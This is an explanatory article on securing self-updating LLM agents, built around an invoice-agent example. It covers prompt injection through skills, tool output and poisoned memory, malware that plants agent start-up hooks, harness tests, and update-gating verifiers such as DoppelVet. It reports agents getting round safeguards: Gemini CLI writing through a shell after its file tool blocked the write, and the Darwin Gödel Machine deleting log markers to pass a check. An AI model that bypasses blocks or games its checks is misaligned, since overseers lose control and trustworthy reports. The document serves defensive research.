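Suppose an attacker takes over the account of the PDF skill's publisher, and the bookkeeper approves the next version without noticing the change. The skill has the short manifest, a working sandbox and no network access, so its script can't reach her passwords or contact the attacker. But it can still read every invoice in the folder, and it can return wrong amounts or a different bank account number, because it is meant to produce those values. A list of approved accounts would stop a payment to the new account, but not an inflated payment to a genuine supplier.

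The script's output also goes into the model's context, and the agent has permissions that the script lacks. If the agent may send email to answer suppliers' questions, the output could include a line asking the agent to send all invoices to "the auditor" for checking. Reading invoices and sending email are both normal for this agent, and together they are enough for a leak. The attacker needs no password or software flaw, and could also try this without the skill by writing the line into an invoice.

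OpenAI recommends testing permissions in combination for this reason, and Noyan proposes prohibiting certain combinations outright. A milder option is for the firm to restrict recipients to known suppliers, although one supplier might then receive another's prices. The firm could also let the agent write drafts that the bookkeeper sends herself.

The harness could also mark confidential data when the agent reads it and block any message that would carry it to an unauthorised recipient, which is part of what Qu and colleagues call data-flow integrity. This is difficult because a model can reword what it has read. To be safe, the harness would have to treat everything the model writes after opening an invoice as confidential, including a harmless reply about delivery dates.

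### Certificates for the whole set of tools

Because permissions combine, adding one tool can make the existing ones more dangerous. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes a capability-bound certificate, which ties an agent's access to its complete set of tools. The issuer lists the tools, puts the list in a standard form and records its hash in the certificate:

H = SHA-256(list of (identifierᵢ, versionᵢ, code hashᵢ, permissionsᵢ) for every tool i)

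When the agent requests access to something, the verifier computes the hash of the agent's current list and refuses if the result differs from H. If a colleague added a web browser to the invoice agent, the agent would lose access to the accounts under Zhou's certificate until a person approved the new set. It would keep access under an ordinary certificate, which identifies only the agent.

The basic check takes about 97 microseconds, so the main burden is the approvals. An agent with 20 tools that each change once a month would need a new certificate almost every working day.

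For closed tools, whose code the issuer can't see, the certificate covers only the public description (name, version and input format), so the operator can change the code without changing the hash. Zhou also deliberately excludes the agent's memory from the certificate, to separate what an agent can do from what it chooses to do. Including memory would cancel the certificate whenever the agent made a note. But with memory excluded, the certificate stays valid even if the supplier notes contain a stranger's bank account number.

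The check also works only if the list of tools is accurate. In a variant that hides the list from the verifier, the agent itself recomputes the hash, so a compromised agent could presumably report its old tools instead of its current ones. A program that the agent can't influence should compile the list.

### When to ask a person

Almost all of these mechanisms sometimes leave the decision to a person. Metere argues that if a harness asks about every irreversible action, busy people will start approving requests without reading them. Sending an email or making a payment is irreversible, but the harness can undo a change to a file if it has kept a copy. Metere proposes asking less often about skills that somebody has verified.

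| Level | Evidence about the skill | Irreversible actions listed in its manifest |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None | A person approves each one |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined it | Allowed and logged |
| Tested | It has also passed a test with hostile agents | Allowed and logged, with checks of the log during the session |
| Formal | A machine-checkable proof, which Metere calls aspirational | As for "tested" |

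While an unverified PDF skill was in use, the bookkeeper would have to approve every email and payment. Once a trusted signer had examined the skill, the harness would no longer require approval for the actions in its manifest. Metere is inconsistent about actions outside the manifest, writing in one passage that they are refused and in another that they are referred to a person. The skill's verification level can't rise during a session, so the agent can't use persuasion to raise it.

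This arrangement makes a signer's mistakes more serious, because the prompts disappear for the irreversible actions that the manifest lists. The test for the "tested" level would catch only some of these mistakes. It checks that the changes an agent made match the log of approved actions, so a deletion that nobody approved fails. But it compares only the type of action and its target, so a payment of the wrong amount to the right account passes, as does a skill that changes nothing but secretly sends out what it reads.

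Metere also tested Enclawed, an open-source harness, with requests generated by ten families of models. It blocked 76.3% of 4,816 hostile requests and almost none of 4,908 legitimate ones. A fuller version, which also monitors behaviour, blocked 80.2% of the hostile requests and 0.6% of the legitimate ones. Metere attributes the misses to requests in which the attacking model failed to produce a real attack. This may be right, but Metere works for a company also called Enclawed.

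Metere claims that people approve everything when there are too many prompts, but offers no measurements. Zhu and colleagues counted prompts, but with simulated users. Over three months of simulated Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the user's habits. A user played by a language model saw a quarter as many prompts with MiniScope as with separate permissions for each action. These figures indicate how often people would have to decide, but not how carefully they would decide. To measure that, researchers would have to plant harmful requests among ordinary ones and count how many of the harmful ones real users approve.

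The content of prompts probably matters as well as their number. OpenAI recommends showing the reviewer the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. The bookkeeper can judge the action if the prompt is "Send 214 invoices to an address outside the firm" rather than "Allow email?"

### What official guidance asks for

The 2026 guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. By that standard, the invoice agent may already be too ambitious, since it sees confidential prices and prepares payments. The main recommendations on permissions are:

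- Give each agent the minimum access for its task, with credentials that expire when the job is done.
- Check authorisation for every request. The agencies describe a customer-support agent that relied on approvals from startup and could still reach account-management functions after an attacker had compromised one of its components.
- Restrict tools to an approved list of tools and versions.
- Require human approval for high-impact actions. The system's designers or operators decide which actions these are, and the agent never does.

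The agencies give outgoing network traffic as an example of an action that may need approval. A firm that required approval for every connection would get the constant prompts that Metere warns about, so it would have to approve most destinations in advance. The guidance includes no estimate of how many attacks its recommendations would prevent or how much work they would interrupt.

*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that the Model Context Protocol recommends starting with minimal scopes and requesting more when necessary. OpenAI, which sells agents, similarly recommends short-lived credentials and pausing for approval when a task exceeds its original limits. It accepts language models as reviewers, but not as the only protection against actions that must never happen automatically.

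The government agencies add that agents must not be able to modify their own privileges. An agent that can edit its own permission settings could remove any limit that the harness reads from them.

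## Which parts of itself an agent may change

An agent has no good reason to edit its own permission settings, but some of its other files are useful only if it can rewrite them. The invoice agent's supplier notes, for example, would be pointless if the agent could never add a supplier to them.

Let s be the agent's persistent state, meaning everything about it that survives from one session to the next, and let u be a proposed update. The new state is

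s′ = F(s, u)

where F is the procedure that applies the update. For a note, F adds a line to a file. For weights, it is a training run. Lin and colleagues use a similar formula and point out that parts of F can belong to s. For example, an agent that can edit its harness can also edit the code that saves its notes, including any check in that code.

Pinning the supplier notes to a hash doesn't work, because the notes are meant to change. If the harness recorded a new hash after every change, it would accept a line from a stranger as readily as a correct one. Capability-bound certificates don't help either, because they don't cover memory. The bookkeeper needs to know whether the agent was permitted to make each change and whose information the change was based on.

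What the agent may do with a saved note also matters. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, separates permission to store something from authority to act on it. The agent may reasonably record that an invoice gave a new bank account, but this doesn't authorise a payment to that account. A plain text file of notes has no field for recording whether the agent may act on each one.

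### From notes to weights

The table lists the kinds of self-update, roughly in order of how much they can change.

| What changes | Who can usually write it | When it takes effect | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory notes | The agent, the user and any program under the user's account | At the next session, or when the agent looks the note up | Delete the line and its copies |
| Skills the agent writes | The same | When a task matches the skill's description | Delete the folder |
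| Settings and start-up hooks | The user, and often the agent and other programs | Usually at the next start | Restore the old file and repair what the hook has done |
| Harness code | The vendor, and the agent if it can write to the program's files | When the program restarts | Reinstall a signed release |
| Weights | Whoever runs the training | When the harness loads the new weights | Return to a saved copy |

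A note changes only what the model reads, while a self-written skill can add a script that nobody has reviewed. A start-up hook runs regardless of what the model decides. The order of the last two rows, weights and harness code, is debatable. New weights affect every decision the model makes, but the harness can still block the resulting actions. A change to the harness code can remove that block.

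Reversing an update can be harder than the table suggests. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, found that deleting a memory file in three coding agents left its text in the session record. Lin and colleagues note that an agent can undo changes to text exactly, but not changes to weights. Restoring a saved copy of the old weights brings back the earlier model, but discards the useful lessons along with the harmful one. The invoice agent uses a vendor's model and can't retrain it, so its owner can ignore the table's last row.

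### Biba and Clark-Wilson

Computer scientists worked on the question of whose information may change what long before there were language models. In 1977 Kenneth Biba proposed giving every program and every piece of data an integrity level. If I(x) is the level of x, his strict rule is:

- Program p may read data d only if I(d) ≥ I(p).
- Program p may write data d only if I(p) ≥ I(d).

If information passes from d₁ through p to d₂, then I(d₁) ≥ I(p) ≥ I(d₂). Less trusted information therefore never flows into more trusted data.

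Suppose invoices have level 1, because anybody can send one, and the supplier notes and the accounts have level 2. At level 1 the agent may read invoices, but it needs level 2 to save a note or enter an amount in the accounts, and at level 2 it may not read invoices. Strict Biba would therefore forbid the agent's whole job. It would also forbid true and harmless notes, such as one stating that a supplier bills in euros, if the agent learned this from the supplier's invoice.

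Biba also described a milder version, the low-water-mark rule. The agent may read anything, but its level falls to that of the least trusted data it has read. The agent could update the notes in a session where the bookkeeper only dictates corrections, but not once it had opened an invoice in that session. Even a correction from the bookkeeper herself would then be blocked, because the invoice would still be in the context and could influence what the model writes. She would have to repeat the correction in a new session, which is inconvenient but workable.

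David Clark and David Wilson took a different approach in 1987, based on bookkeeping, where people change the accounts often but only in set ways. In their model, important data may change only through approved procedures. A procedure that receives outside information must turn it into valid data or reject it. The system records every change and keeps a list of who may run which procedure on which data. The person who approves a procedure may not run it. A separate check confirms that the data are still consistent.

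Under Clark-Wilson, the invoice agent wouldn't write free text into the supplier notes. It would fill in a form, and the procedure would check each entry:

```
supplier:  Miller       must exist in the accounts
field:     discount     must be on a fixed list
value:     3%           must be between 0 and 10%
source:    bookkeeper   the harness fills this in
```

The list of fields would leave out bank accounts, which only the bookkeeper could change, after calling the supplier on a number she already had. It would also have no field for an instruction to send all invoices to "the auditor". But the procedure checks a note's form, not whether it is true, so a dishonest supplier could still get a genuine discount removed by stating on an invoice that the prices already include it. To prevent this, the procedure could apply Biba's idea to the source and accept discounts only from the bookkeeper.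 The firm would also lose useful notes that fit no field, such as a note that one supplier's scans are always upside down.

For this agent, Clark-Wilson is the more practical of the two models, but it works only if the agent has no other way to write to the file. Li, Huang and colleagues tested this kind of limit in Google's Gemini CLI, whose file tool blocked writes outside the project folder. In all five runs with a real model, the agent used a shell command to write the file, and in four of them it did so after the file tool had blocked the write. The operating system therefore has to protect the notes.

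### Poisoned notes

Without such limits, an attacker can get false notes into an agent's memory through the texts it reads. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four channels for writing to memory and six classes of attack. It reports that agents which save and look up memories more readily are easier to exploit, and that existing defences against prompt injection don't cover these attacks. One likely reason the defences miss them is that a poisoned note needn't contain an order. It can be a simple statement, such as "Miller has moved to a new bank", that can do damage weeks later.

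*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents without defences. Poisoned memory shifted their answers towards the attacker's target in 55% to 67% of cases. The same agents completed between 91% and 97% of tasks correctly when their memory was clean, so doing well on ordinary tasks does not show that an agent can resist poisoning. Poison that arrived through a tool or another agent succeeded more often than poison in the user's own input. This puts the invoice agent at greater risk, because it gets nearly all its information through a tool.

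A poisoned note can also sit in memory without having any effect. *MemoryDojo* (2026) measured separately how often later tasks retrieved the poison and how often the agent then did what the attacker wanted. In the runs below, the researchers planted the poison in the first session.

| Memory system | Model | Poison retrieved | Attacker's goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letta | GPT-5.6-Luna | 72.2% | 46.3% |
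| Letta | GLM-5.3-Flash | 100% | 15.1% |
| Graphiti | GPT-5.4-mini | 38.1% | 0.3% |

With GLM, the agent retrieved the poison every time but mostly didn't act on it. A filter that counts only retrieved poison would rate this combination the worst of the three, although the attack succeeded three times as often with Luna.

A note stays in memory across tasks, so a low success rate per task is less reassuring than it would be for a single email. If the tasks were independent, a 15.1% chance of success in each would give the attacker about an 80% chance of at least one success in ten tasks. Real tasks are probably not independent, because a model that does not follow a note once is likely not to follow it again in a similar situation. The 80% figure is therefore too high for ten similar invoices.

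Scanning the notes before saving them has not worked well so far. Lin and colleagues tried 40 attacks on Hermes, an open-source agent designed to improve itself. They report that all 40 persisted and that Hermes's security scanner blocked one. These figures seem inconsistent, since a blocked attack shouldn't have persisted, but the scanner clearly made almost no difference.

### Start-up hooks

Malware can change an agent's settings without going through the model. Tenable's *Your AI agent’s config is now the payload* (2026) analyses a version of the Mini Shai-Hulud worm, from the same family as the malware in the TanStack attack. Once on a developer's machine, the worm searches the home folder for the settings of coding agents and adds a hook that runs the malware at the start of every session. It keeps the developer's own hooks, so nothing stops working. For agents that read instruction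 files, it adds instructions for the model to run the malware's command and not mention it.

The worm spreads by copying itself into every project the developer can change, and anyone who then opens such a project in a coding agent may run it too. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* counts 121 repositories affected by one variant, Miasma. Fogel (2026), of the security company Pillar, reports that a later variant reached 73 of Microsoft's repositories. According to SafeDep, most of these commands run only after the developer has accepted a one-time request to trust the project, but Fogel writes that several run with no prompt. The difference may be small in practice, since SafeDep says developers accept the request without reading it.

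Other attackers have used the same technique for targeted break-ins. *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises a case from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). A group that Google links to North Korea posed as recruiters to get into cryptocurrency companies, then changed the Claude Code settings in the companies' internal projects so that starting the agent downloaded a backdoor. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) describes a cruder attempt, where an instruction file in a Downloads folder was meant to make Codex install a malicious package.

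A setting can do harm without running a command. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026), in *Beyond source code*, found two settings files that made Claude Code send its requests to an unknown company's server instead of Anthropic's. Whoever runs such a server can read any prompts, source code and passwords in the requests, and could send back their own instructions. The files also turned off error reports and cost warnings. Google reports no theft through these servers, which may only resell cheap access to the model.

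Unlike notes, settings are easy to pin, because they rarely change and the agent doesn't need to change them. Tenable recommends recording the hashes of settings files and stopping automated builds if one differs. That protects the files in shared projects, but the worm also changes settings in the developer's home folder, which a build server never checks. Before running any hook, the harness would have to check the hashes of those settings against a record that the malware can't rewrite.

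### How three coding agents protect their own settings

Li, Huang and colleagues tested whether agents can change their own settings and records. They ran Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI in isolated containers and replaced the model with a script that issued fixed tool calls. The results therefore show what each harness permits, regardless of what a model would do. In "edits" mode, the agent may change files without asking, and in "bypass" mode, it may do almost anything without asking.

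| Test | Claude Code 2.1.289 | Codex 0.160.0 | Gemini CLI 0.62.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could write its own settings in edits mode | No | No | Yes |
| Could write its own settings in bypass mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Could rewrite the record of its session in bypass mode | Yes | Yes | No |
| Loaded its own notes in the next session | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loaded a forged message when resuming a session | Yes | Yes | Yes |

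Outside bypass mode, Codex relies on an operating system sandbox, and Claude Code relies on requests for approval. The sandbox is better suited to an agent that works overnight, because nobody has to answer a prompt. Gemini CLI's refusal to rewrite its session record is a weak safeguard, because it came from a filter on one way of writing commands and nothing protected the file itself.

The tests show that the agents could write to their settings files, but not that the products would then follow the changed settings. Each result comes from only a few runs per product, and updates since the tested versions may already have changed some results.

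Forging an entry in a saved session, the last row of the table, gives an attacker more power than planting a false note, because all three agents treated the forged entry as a message from the user. Malware that can write to the invoice agent's session file could therefore insert an instruction that seems to come from the bookkeeper. A procedure that accepts discounts only from her would accept a forged discount unless the harness kept its own record of what she typed.

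The simplest way to protect the invoice agent is to run it under a separate account that can read the agent's settings and program files but not write to them. The firm's administrator would make any changes. This restriction has little downside because the agent never needs to edit these files to process an invoice.

### Harm without an attacker

Self-updates can also make an agent less safe even when nobody attacks it. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls this misevolution and tests for it in updates to an agent's notes, tools, workflows (the fixed steps the agent follows) and weights.

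| What changed | Agents tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | A coding agent with Qwen3-Coder-480B, after three rounds of summarising its own work | Refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% |
| Workflow | A coding system with Qwen2.5-72B, after 20 rounds of optimisation | Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6% |
| Self-written tools | Eight models, 25 pairs of tasks | Unsafe behaviour in 65.5% of cases on average |
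| Tools from the internet | Six models, 371 samples with hidden malicious code | The best model refused 7.3% |
| Weights | Several open models that had trained on data they generated | Safety scores fell for all of them |

The workflow result arose because the optimised system wrote three answers and tended to choose the most detailed. For a harmful request, a detailed answer is usually worse than a vague one or a refusal. Nobody had told the system to be less careful, and the new workflow looked harmless.

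The clearest example for a firm is a simulated customer-service agent that kept a record of its past cases. Its behaviour was stable for about 50 rounds, but then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began refunding people who weren't entitled to it. The invoice agent might similarly notice that the bookkeeper is pleased when a batch finishes early and start skipping the slow checks. Neither Biba nor Clark-Wilson would necessarily prevent this, because the praise is genuine and comes from a trusted person.

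In a wider test of 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, models behaved unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average when they had such records, and in none when they didn't. Shao and colleagues wrote the records themselves to contain a tempting shortcut, so the figure indicates how strongly bad experience can mislead a model, not how often an agent would acquire such experience.

The 65.5% for self-written tools is also hard to interpret because the test doesn't separate the effect of reuse from ordinary bad programming. Each pair of tasks targeted a known type of security flaw, and models often write flawed code whether or not they keep it for later. The paper's introduction gives "over 76%" for this test, but that is the result for GPT-4o, which did worst of the eight models. The fall in refusals after note-taking is better evidence because it compares the same model's results on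 the same test before and after, though part of the fall may come from filling the context with coding advice of any kind.

Simple countermeasures helped but did not restore the original level of safety. Telling the coding agent to treat its notes as references, not rules, raised its refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%. Extra safety training raised one retrained model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%. An instruction to check outside tools before using them worked better, raising the best model's refusals of malicious samples from 7.3% to 69.0%.

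All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that experience from harmless tasks can also reduce safety in agents that browse the web or act in a physical or simulated environment. This makes the general finding more credible, but the exact figures from the tests above still come from one study.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 research system from Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia, rewrites its own harness code. It proposes a change, tests the new version on programming tasks and keeps versions that work. Starting from a simple coding agent, it raised its score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, from 20% to 50%. Gains of this size are the main argument for letting agents change more than their notes.

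The researchers also used it to reduce how often the agent claimed to have used a tool when it hadn't. Their check for these false claims relied on markers that the harness wrote into its log whenever a tool ran. One version got a perfect score by removing the code that wrote the markers, which kept the check from detecting the fault but didn't fix it.

This could happen without any wish to deceive, because the system kept whatever scored well and disabling the check was one way to score well. Restricting which files the agent may edit would have blocked this route, but the markers were in the harness code that the experiment was meant to improve. The researchers noticed the problem because they had kept the history of every version. Anyone who tests an agent's updates therefore has to keep the test, and the records it depends on, where the agent can't edit them.

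## Testing an update before it is kept

Pre-commit verification tests a self-update on an isolated copy of the agent before it can affect real work. The harness copies the agent's persistent state, applies the update to the copy, and adds it to the real state only if the result passes its checks. For example, if the invoice agent proposes the note "Miller's prices already include the discount", the harness could have a copy with that note process last month's invoices, then compare its entries with those the bookkeeper approved.

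Testing an update before keeping it matters because agents write new notes and skills with the old ones in their context. A mistake can therefore reappear in later notes with no record of where it came from.

Before keeping an update, a designer can require a proof, a test or a judgement. A proof covers every possible case if its assumptions hold, while a test suite covers only the cases somebody put in it. A judge, usually another language model, reads the update or a record of its behaviour and gives an opinion. The judge may catch a problem nobody thought to test for, but it may also be wrong. Chen and colleagues warn that an update's success on a task is evidence that it is useful but doesn't permit the agent to reuse it more widely.

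### The Gödel machine

The idea of requiring a proof is older than language-model agents. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It starts with axioms about its hardware, its initial code and its environment, and with a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes. It then searches for a rewrite together with a proof that

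utility of switching to the rewrite now > utility of keeping the current code and searching further

The right-hand side of the inequality includes any better rewrite that the current code might find later. A proof of the inequality therefore also shows that waiting isn't worthwhile, which is why Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal. The rewrite may replace even the part of the program that searches for proofs.

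All of this depends on the axioms and the utility function. If the function counted processed invoices but ignored payments to wrong accounts, the machine might prove that skipping the account check is useful, and by that measure it would be correct. The machine also has to ignore every improvement it can't prove is useful.

That would exclude nearly every update to agents built on language models. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an extra tool, which may help an agent or confuse it depending on how its model was trained. Nobody has axioms that could be used to prove whether the tool will help.

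Another limit would remain even with better axioms. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no automatic gate can accept all real improvements and nothing else. Suppose such a gate exists and always reaches a decision. Someone could then write an update that runs the gate on the update's own code, works badly if the gate accepts it, and works well if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. The paper also shows that a randomised gate with an error rate of at most one third is impossible.

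The result is closely related to Rice's theorem, as they acknowledge, and the same workaround applies, which is to refuse some good updates.

### SEVerA: proving a narrower property

Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, don't try to prove that a new agent is better. They prove that it obeys a specification written by its owner, and measure by ordinary tests how well it does its job. If Φ(x) says which inputs are valid and Ψ(x, y) says which outputs y are acceptable for input x, an agent program f has to satisfy

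for every input x: if Φ(x) holds, then Ψ(x, f(x)) holds

In SEVerA, a language model writes candidate programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. These programs call other language models, whose answers nobody can predict, so SEVerA wraps each call in a contract, a set of conditions that the answer must meet. The wrapper asks the model up to five times and reports which conditions the last answer failed. If no answer passes, a simple fallback program supplies one that Dafny has already proved acceptable.

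For the invoice agent, the contract could require that every proposed payment go to an approved account and not exceed the invoice total. The fallback would be to propose no payment. Whatever the model writes, the wrapper returns either an answer that passed the check or the fallback, so the contract holds even after retraining. This is a considerable advantage for a self-updating agent, because a proof about one set of weights would no longer apply after the next training run.

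Banerjee and colleagues tested SEVerA on simulated customer-service conversations, using the small model Qwen3-8B. The specification covered a shop's and an airline's rules, such as those on refunds.

| Method | Retail: requests resolved | Retail: rule violations | Airline: requests resolved | Airline: rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 11.3% | 76.3% | 13.2% | 68.4% |
| SEVerA without the specification | 49.4% | 10.3% | 44.7% | 25.5% |
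| SEVerA | 53.6% | 0% | 52.6% | 0% |

The rules didn't make the agent less useful here. Banerjee and colleagues think the rules helped, because candidate programs that relied on forbidden shortcuts were eliminated early. But the airline test had no more than 40 tasks, so a difference of eight percentage points is about three tasks. SEVerA used a fallback in 15.6% of retail cases and 21.6% of airline cases.

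The proof guarantees only what the specification states. An invoice agent that never paid anyone would therefore satisfy the payment contract. In a test with mathematical word problems, the specification required each answer to be a well-formed expression, and all of them were, but only 66.0% were correct.

SEVerA's proof also assumes that the owner's axioms and the contracts of its ready-made components are true, and that the program that translates the finished agent from Dafny into Python is correct. The specifications don't limit running time or the number of model calls, so a proved agent could still be very expensive to run.

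### Tests in place of proofs

Most of what an owner wants from an update is hard to write as a formula, so the update has to be tested. The Darwin Gödel Machine first gave each new version of itself ten programming tasks and moved the more promising versions on to larger sets, up to 200 tasks. To enter the archive, a version only had to run and still be able to edit code, even if it scored lower than its predecessor. Two ancestors of the best version had scored lower than the versions they came from, so a rule requiring improvement at every step would have discarded them.

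That leniency suits an archive, where a weak version is not used for real work, but a version that handles a firm's invoices needs a stricter rule. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the tests leave out properties such as safety, self-modification could amplify misalignment over successive generations.

A test suite should also fail when the system is broken. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) combines exhaustive checks of a small model of the system with deliberately broken models that the checker has to reject. The bookkeeper's firm could do something similar by adding a note that tells the agent to skip the account check, then running the tests. If the tests still pass, they don't cover that check.

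### Verifier-as-Gatekeeper

Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, combine tests with a judge in a system called Verifier-as-Gatekeeper. Their agent solves tasks on a computer's command line and, after each round, writes down reusable skills for the next one. New skills start in a "cold" store that the agent can't read. To leave it, a skill has to pass three critics:

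- A fixed program checks that the skill has the required fields.
- A replay runs the agent on 14 separate tasks with and without the skill. The success rate must not fall.
- A language model looks for invented facts, contradictions with existing skills and unsafe advice.

Skills that pass the first gate become "warm". The agent loads only "hot" skills, which must also pass a second gate, because two skills that are harmless separately can give conflicting advice. This gate adds warm skills to the hot set one at a time, keeping each only if it improves the measured success of the whole set.

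Shang and colleagues compared this with an agent that kept every skill it wrote. The percentages are the share of 50 tasks solved.

| Round | Success, keeping everything | Skills | Success, with the gates | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 35 | 52% | 5 |
| 2 | 60% | 68 | 58% | 15 |
| 3 | 62% | 105 | 62% | 25 |
| 4 | 52% | 141 | 68% | 30 |
| 5 | 50% | 179 | 72% | 37 |

Removing the replay lowered performance by ten percentage points by round 5, more than removing any other part. Without the second gate, the agent loaded 58 skills and solved 64% of tasks, which supports the claim that harmless skills can conflict. Deleting eight harmful skills from the ungated agent afterwards recovered only 1.7 of the 12.3 points it had lost since its peak, so there is a good case for checking skills before keeping them.

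The size of the benefit is less certain. The agent had learned its skills from the same 50 tasks, and the margin of error on each percentage is roughly 15 points either way. On 200 other command-line tasks, the agent scored 69.0% with gated skills and 65.5% with ungated ones, a much smaller gap. The replay also has to run the agent, which is a language model, although Shang and colleagues call the replay cheap because it needs no language-model calls.

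A more basic safety problem is that "harmful" in this study mostly means "lowers the success rate". A skill that solves more tasks by skipping an approval step would pass the replay and might well enter the hot set. The language-model critic could flag it, but it examines only the skill's text, not what the agent does with the skill.

### Why identical evidence gives identical verdicts

Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *DoppelVet*, make this problem precise with a small computer game in which an agent has to reach a destination without disturbing the sushi on a conveyor belt. The game's ordinary verifier receives two numbers, the task reward and the number of steps. They ran every possible update and found four with a reward of 50 in 5 steps. On a separate safety measure, two of these scored 50 because their route leaves the sushi alone, and the other two scored 0 because theirs displaces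 it.

Let r(u) be everything that the verifier receives about update u, and let g be the rule that turns this evidence into a verdict. The argument then runs:

1. The verdict on an update depends only on the evidence, so it is g(r(u)).
2. Updates u and v produce exactly the same evidence: r(u) = r(v).
3. Therefore g(r(u)) = g(r(v)), and both updates receive the same verdict.
4. One of them is harmful and the other is safe.
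5. Therefore the verifier either accepts a harmful update or rejects a safe one.

Duan and colleagues call u and v verifier-equivalent. Recalibrating the verifier, for instance by demanding a higher reward or correcting its confidence scores, cannot distinguish them. Any such correction is a function c of the same evidence, so r(u) = r(v) implies c(r(u)) = c(r(v)). A stricter threshold can reject both sushi routes and a looser one can accept both, but no threshold can accept only one. A coin toss could separate them by chance, but it would be as likely to keep the wrong one.

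The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must deny a premise. Premise 4 is sometimes false, since equivalent updates can be equally safe. Two of the six games that Duan and colleagues examined had no harmful equivalents. They also made small changes to notes for customer-service agents and obtained 168 pairs of notes with identical task rewards. In 28 of these pairs, one note led to more rule violations than the other, so the problem is real, though most pairs didn't show it.

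Premise 2 is the one a designer can change. If the verifier also receives a record of each step, it has different evidence for the two sushi routes, and the argument no longer applies. Experiments are needed to find out whether the verifier then detects the harm.

Suppose the invoice agent proposes a note that makes it stop comparing account numbers with the supplier file. If every test invoice has a genuine account number, the final entries will be the same with and without the note. A verifier that checks only the entries won't detect the change. Somebody who reads the records of both runs side by side will notice that one is missing the account number check.

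### How DoppelVet compares two updates

DoppelVet makes this kind of comparison deliberately. It adds a stage to an existing verifier and works as follows.

**Finding an alternative.** DoppelVet generates variants of the proposed update u. For a small program, it can list the possibilities. For a note, a language model changes one condition, such as whether the agent must check something before using a tool. DoppelVet runs every variant on an isolated copy of the same state in the same m test situations, and discards those whose evidence differs from that of u in any respect. From the rest it picks the variant whose behaviour differs most:

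D(u, v) = (1/m) · Σ d(τᵢ(u), τᵢ(v))

Here τᵢ(u) is the visible record of the run with update u in situation i, and d measures how much two records differ. In the sushi game, d counts the board squares and intermediate rewards that don't match. This stage uses no information about which update is safe. If no equivalent variant behaves differently, DoppelVet abstains.

**Comparing the runs.** A language model reads both records and scores the risk of u compared with the alternative v. Such judges can favour whichever text comes first, so DoppelVet asks twice, with the order reversed, and averages the scores:

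R = ½ · (score with u first + score with u second)

DoppelVet compares the score R with two thresholds set beforehand on separate cases. It admits the update u if R is below the lower threshold, rejects it if R reaches the upper one, and abstains in between. It also abstains if the two orders lead to contradictory answers. An admitted update must still pass fixed checks, for example of its format. After a rejection or an abstention, the agent's state stays as it was.

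### How well the comparison works

Duan and colleagues report most results as AUC, the area under a curve that plots harmful updates caught against safe updates wrongly flagged. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful update has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The table compares the same judges in two setups, one where they read only the proposed update's run and one where they are part of DoppelVet. "Games" means small grid worlds like the sushi game, and "tool use" means customer-service conversations.

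| Judge | Games, one run | Games, DoppelVet | Tool use, one run | Tool use, DoppelVet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.493 | 0.925 | 0.674 | 0.855 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.983 | 0.984 | 0.752 | 0.940 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.895 | 0.937 |
| Mean of nine models | 0.762 | 0.940 | 0.681 | 0.826 |

On average, the share of wrongly ordered pairs fell from 24% to 6% in the games and from 32% to 17% in tool use. In the games, the strongest models hardly needed the comparison because a record of the proposed run was enough for them. In tool use, even Claude Opus 5 gained from it, so the method can help strong judges too.

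The tool-use figures somewhat overstate DoppelVet's performance, because the second run in that test came from an agent without the note, and Duan and colleagues had made sure that it broke no rules. In normal operation, DoppelVet has to build its own alternative, which may not be safe. On ATBench, a public collection of agent records, adding a randomly chosen safe record raised the AUC from 0.646 to 0.717, and adding a well-matched one raised it to 0.771. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having any safe example to compare with.

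In a longer test, 464 game programs each went through ten rounds of self-updates. A program counted as "degraded" if its hidden score, which includes side effects, fell below its starting level.

| Rule for keeping updates | Ever degraded | Degraded at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 30.39% | 7.76% |
| Judge that reads one run | 10.78% | 4.74% |
| Several critics, as in Verifier-as-Gatekeeper | 6.68% | 3.88% |
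| DoppelVet | 0.43% | 0% |

Under the original rule, 141 of the 464 programs degraded at some point, compared with two under DoppelVet. Any judge of behaviour improves on the original rule, so the drop from 6.68% is a better measure of what the comparison adds. That drop doesn't show how DoppelVet would perform against Shang and colleagues' full system, because the critics in this test only read records and didn't run the replays that had mattered most. DoppelVet kept 89.58% of the safe updates it was offered, so it didn't succeed simply by refusing every update.

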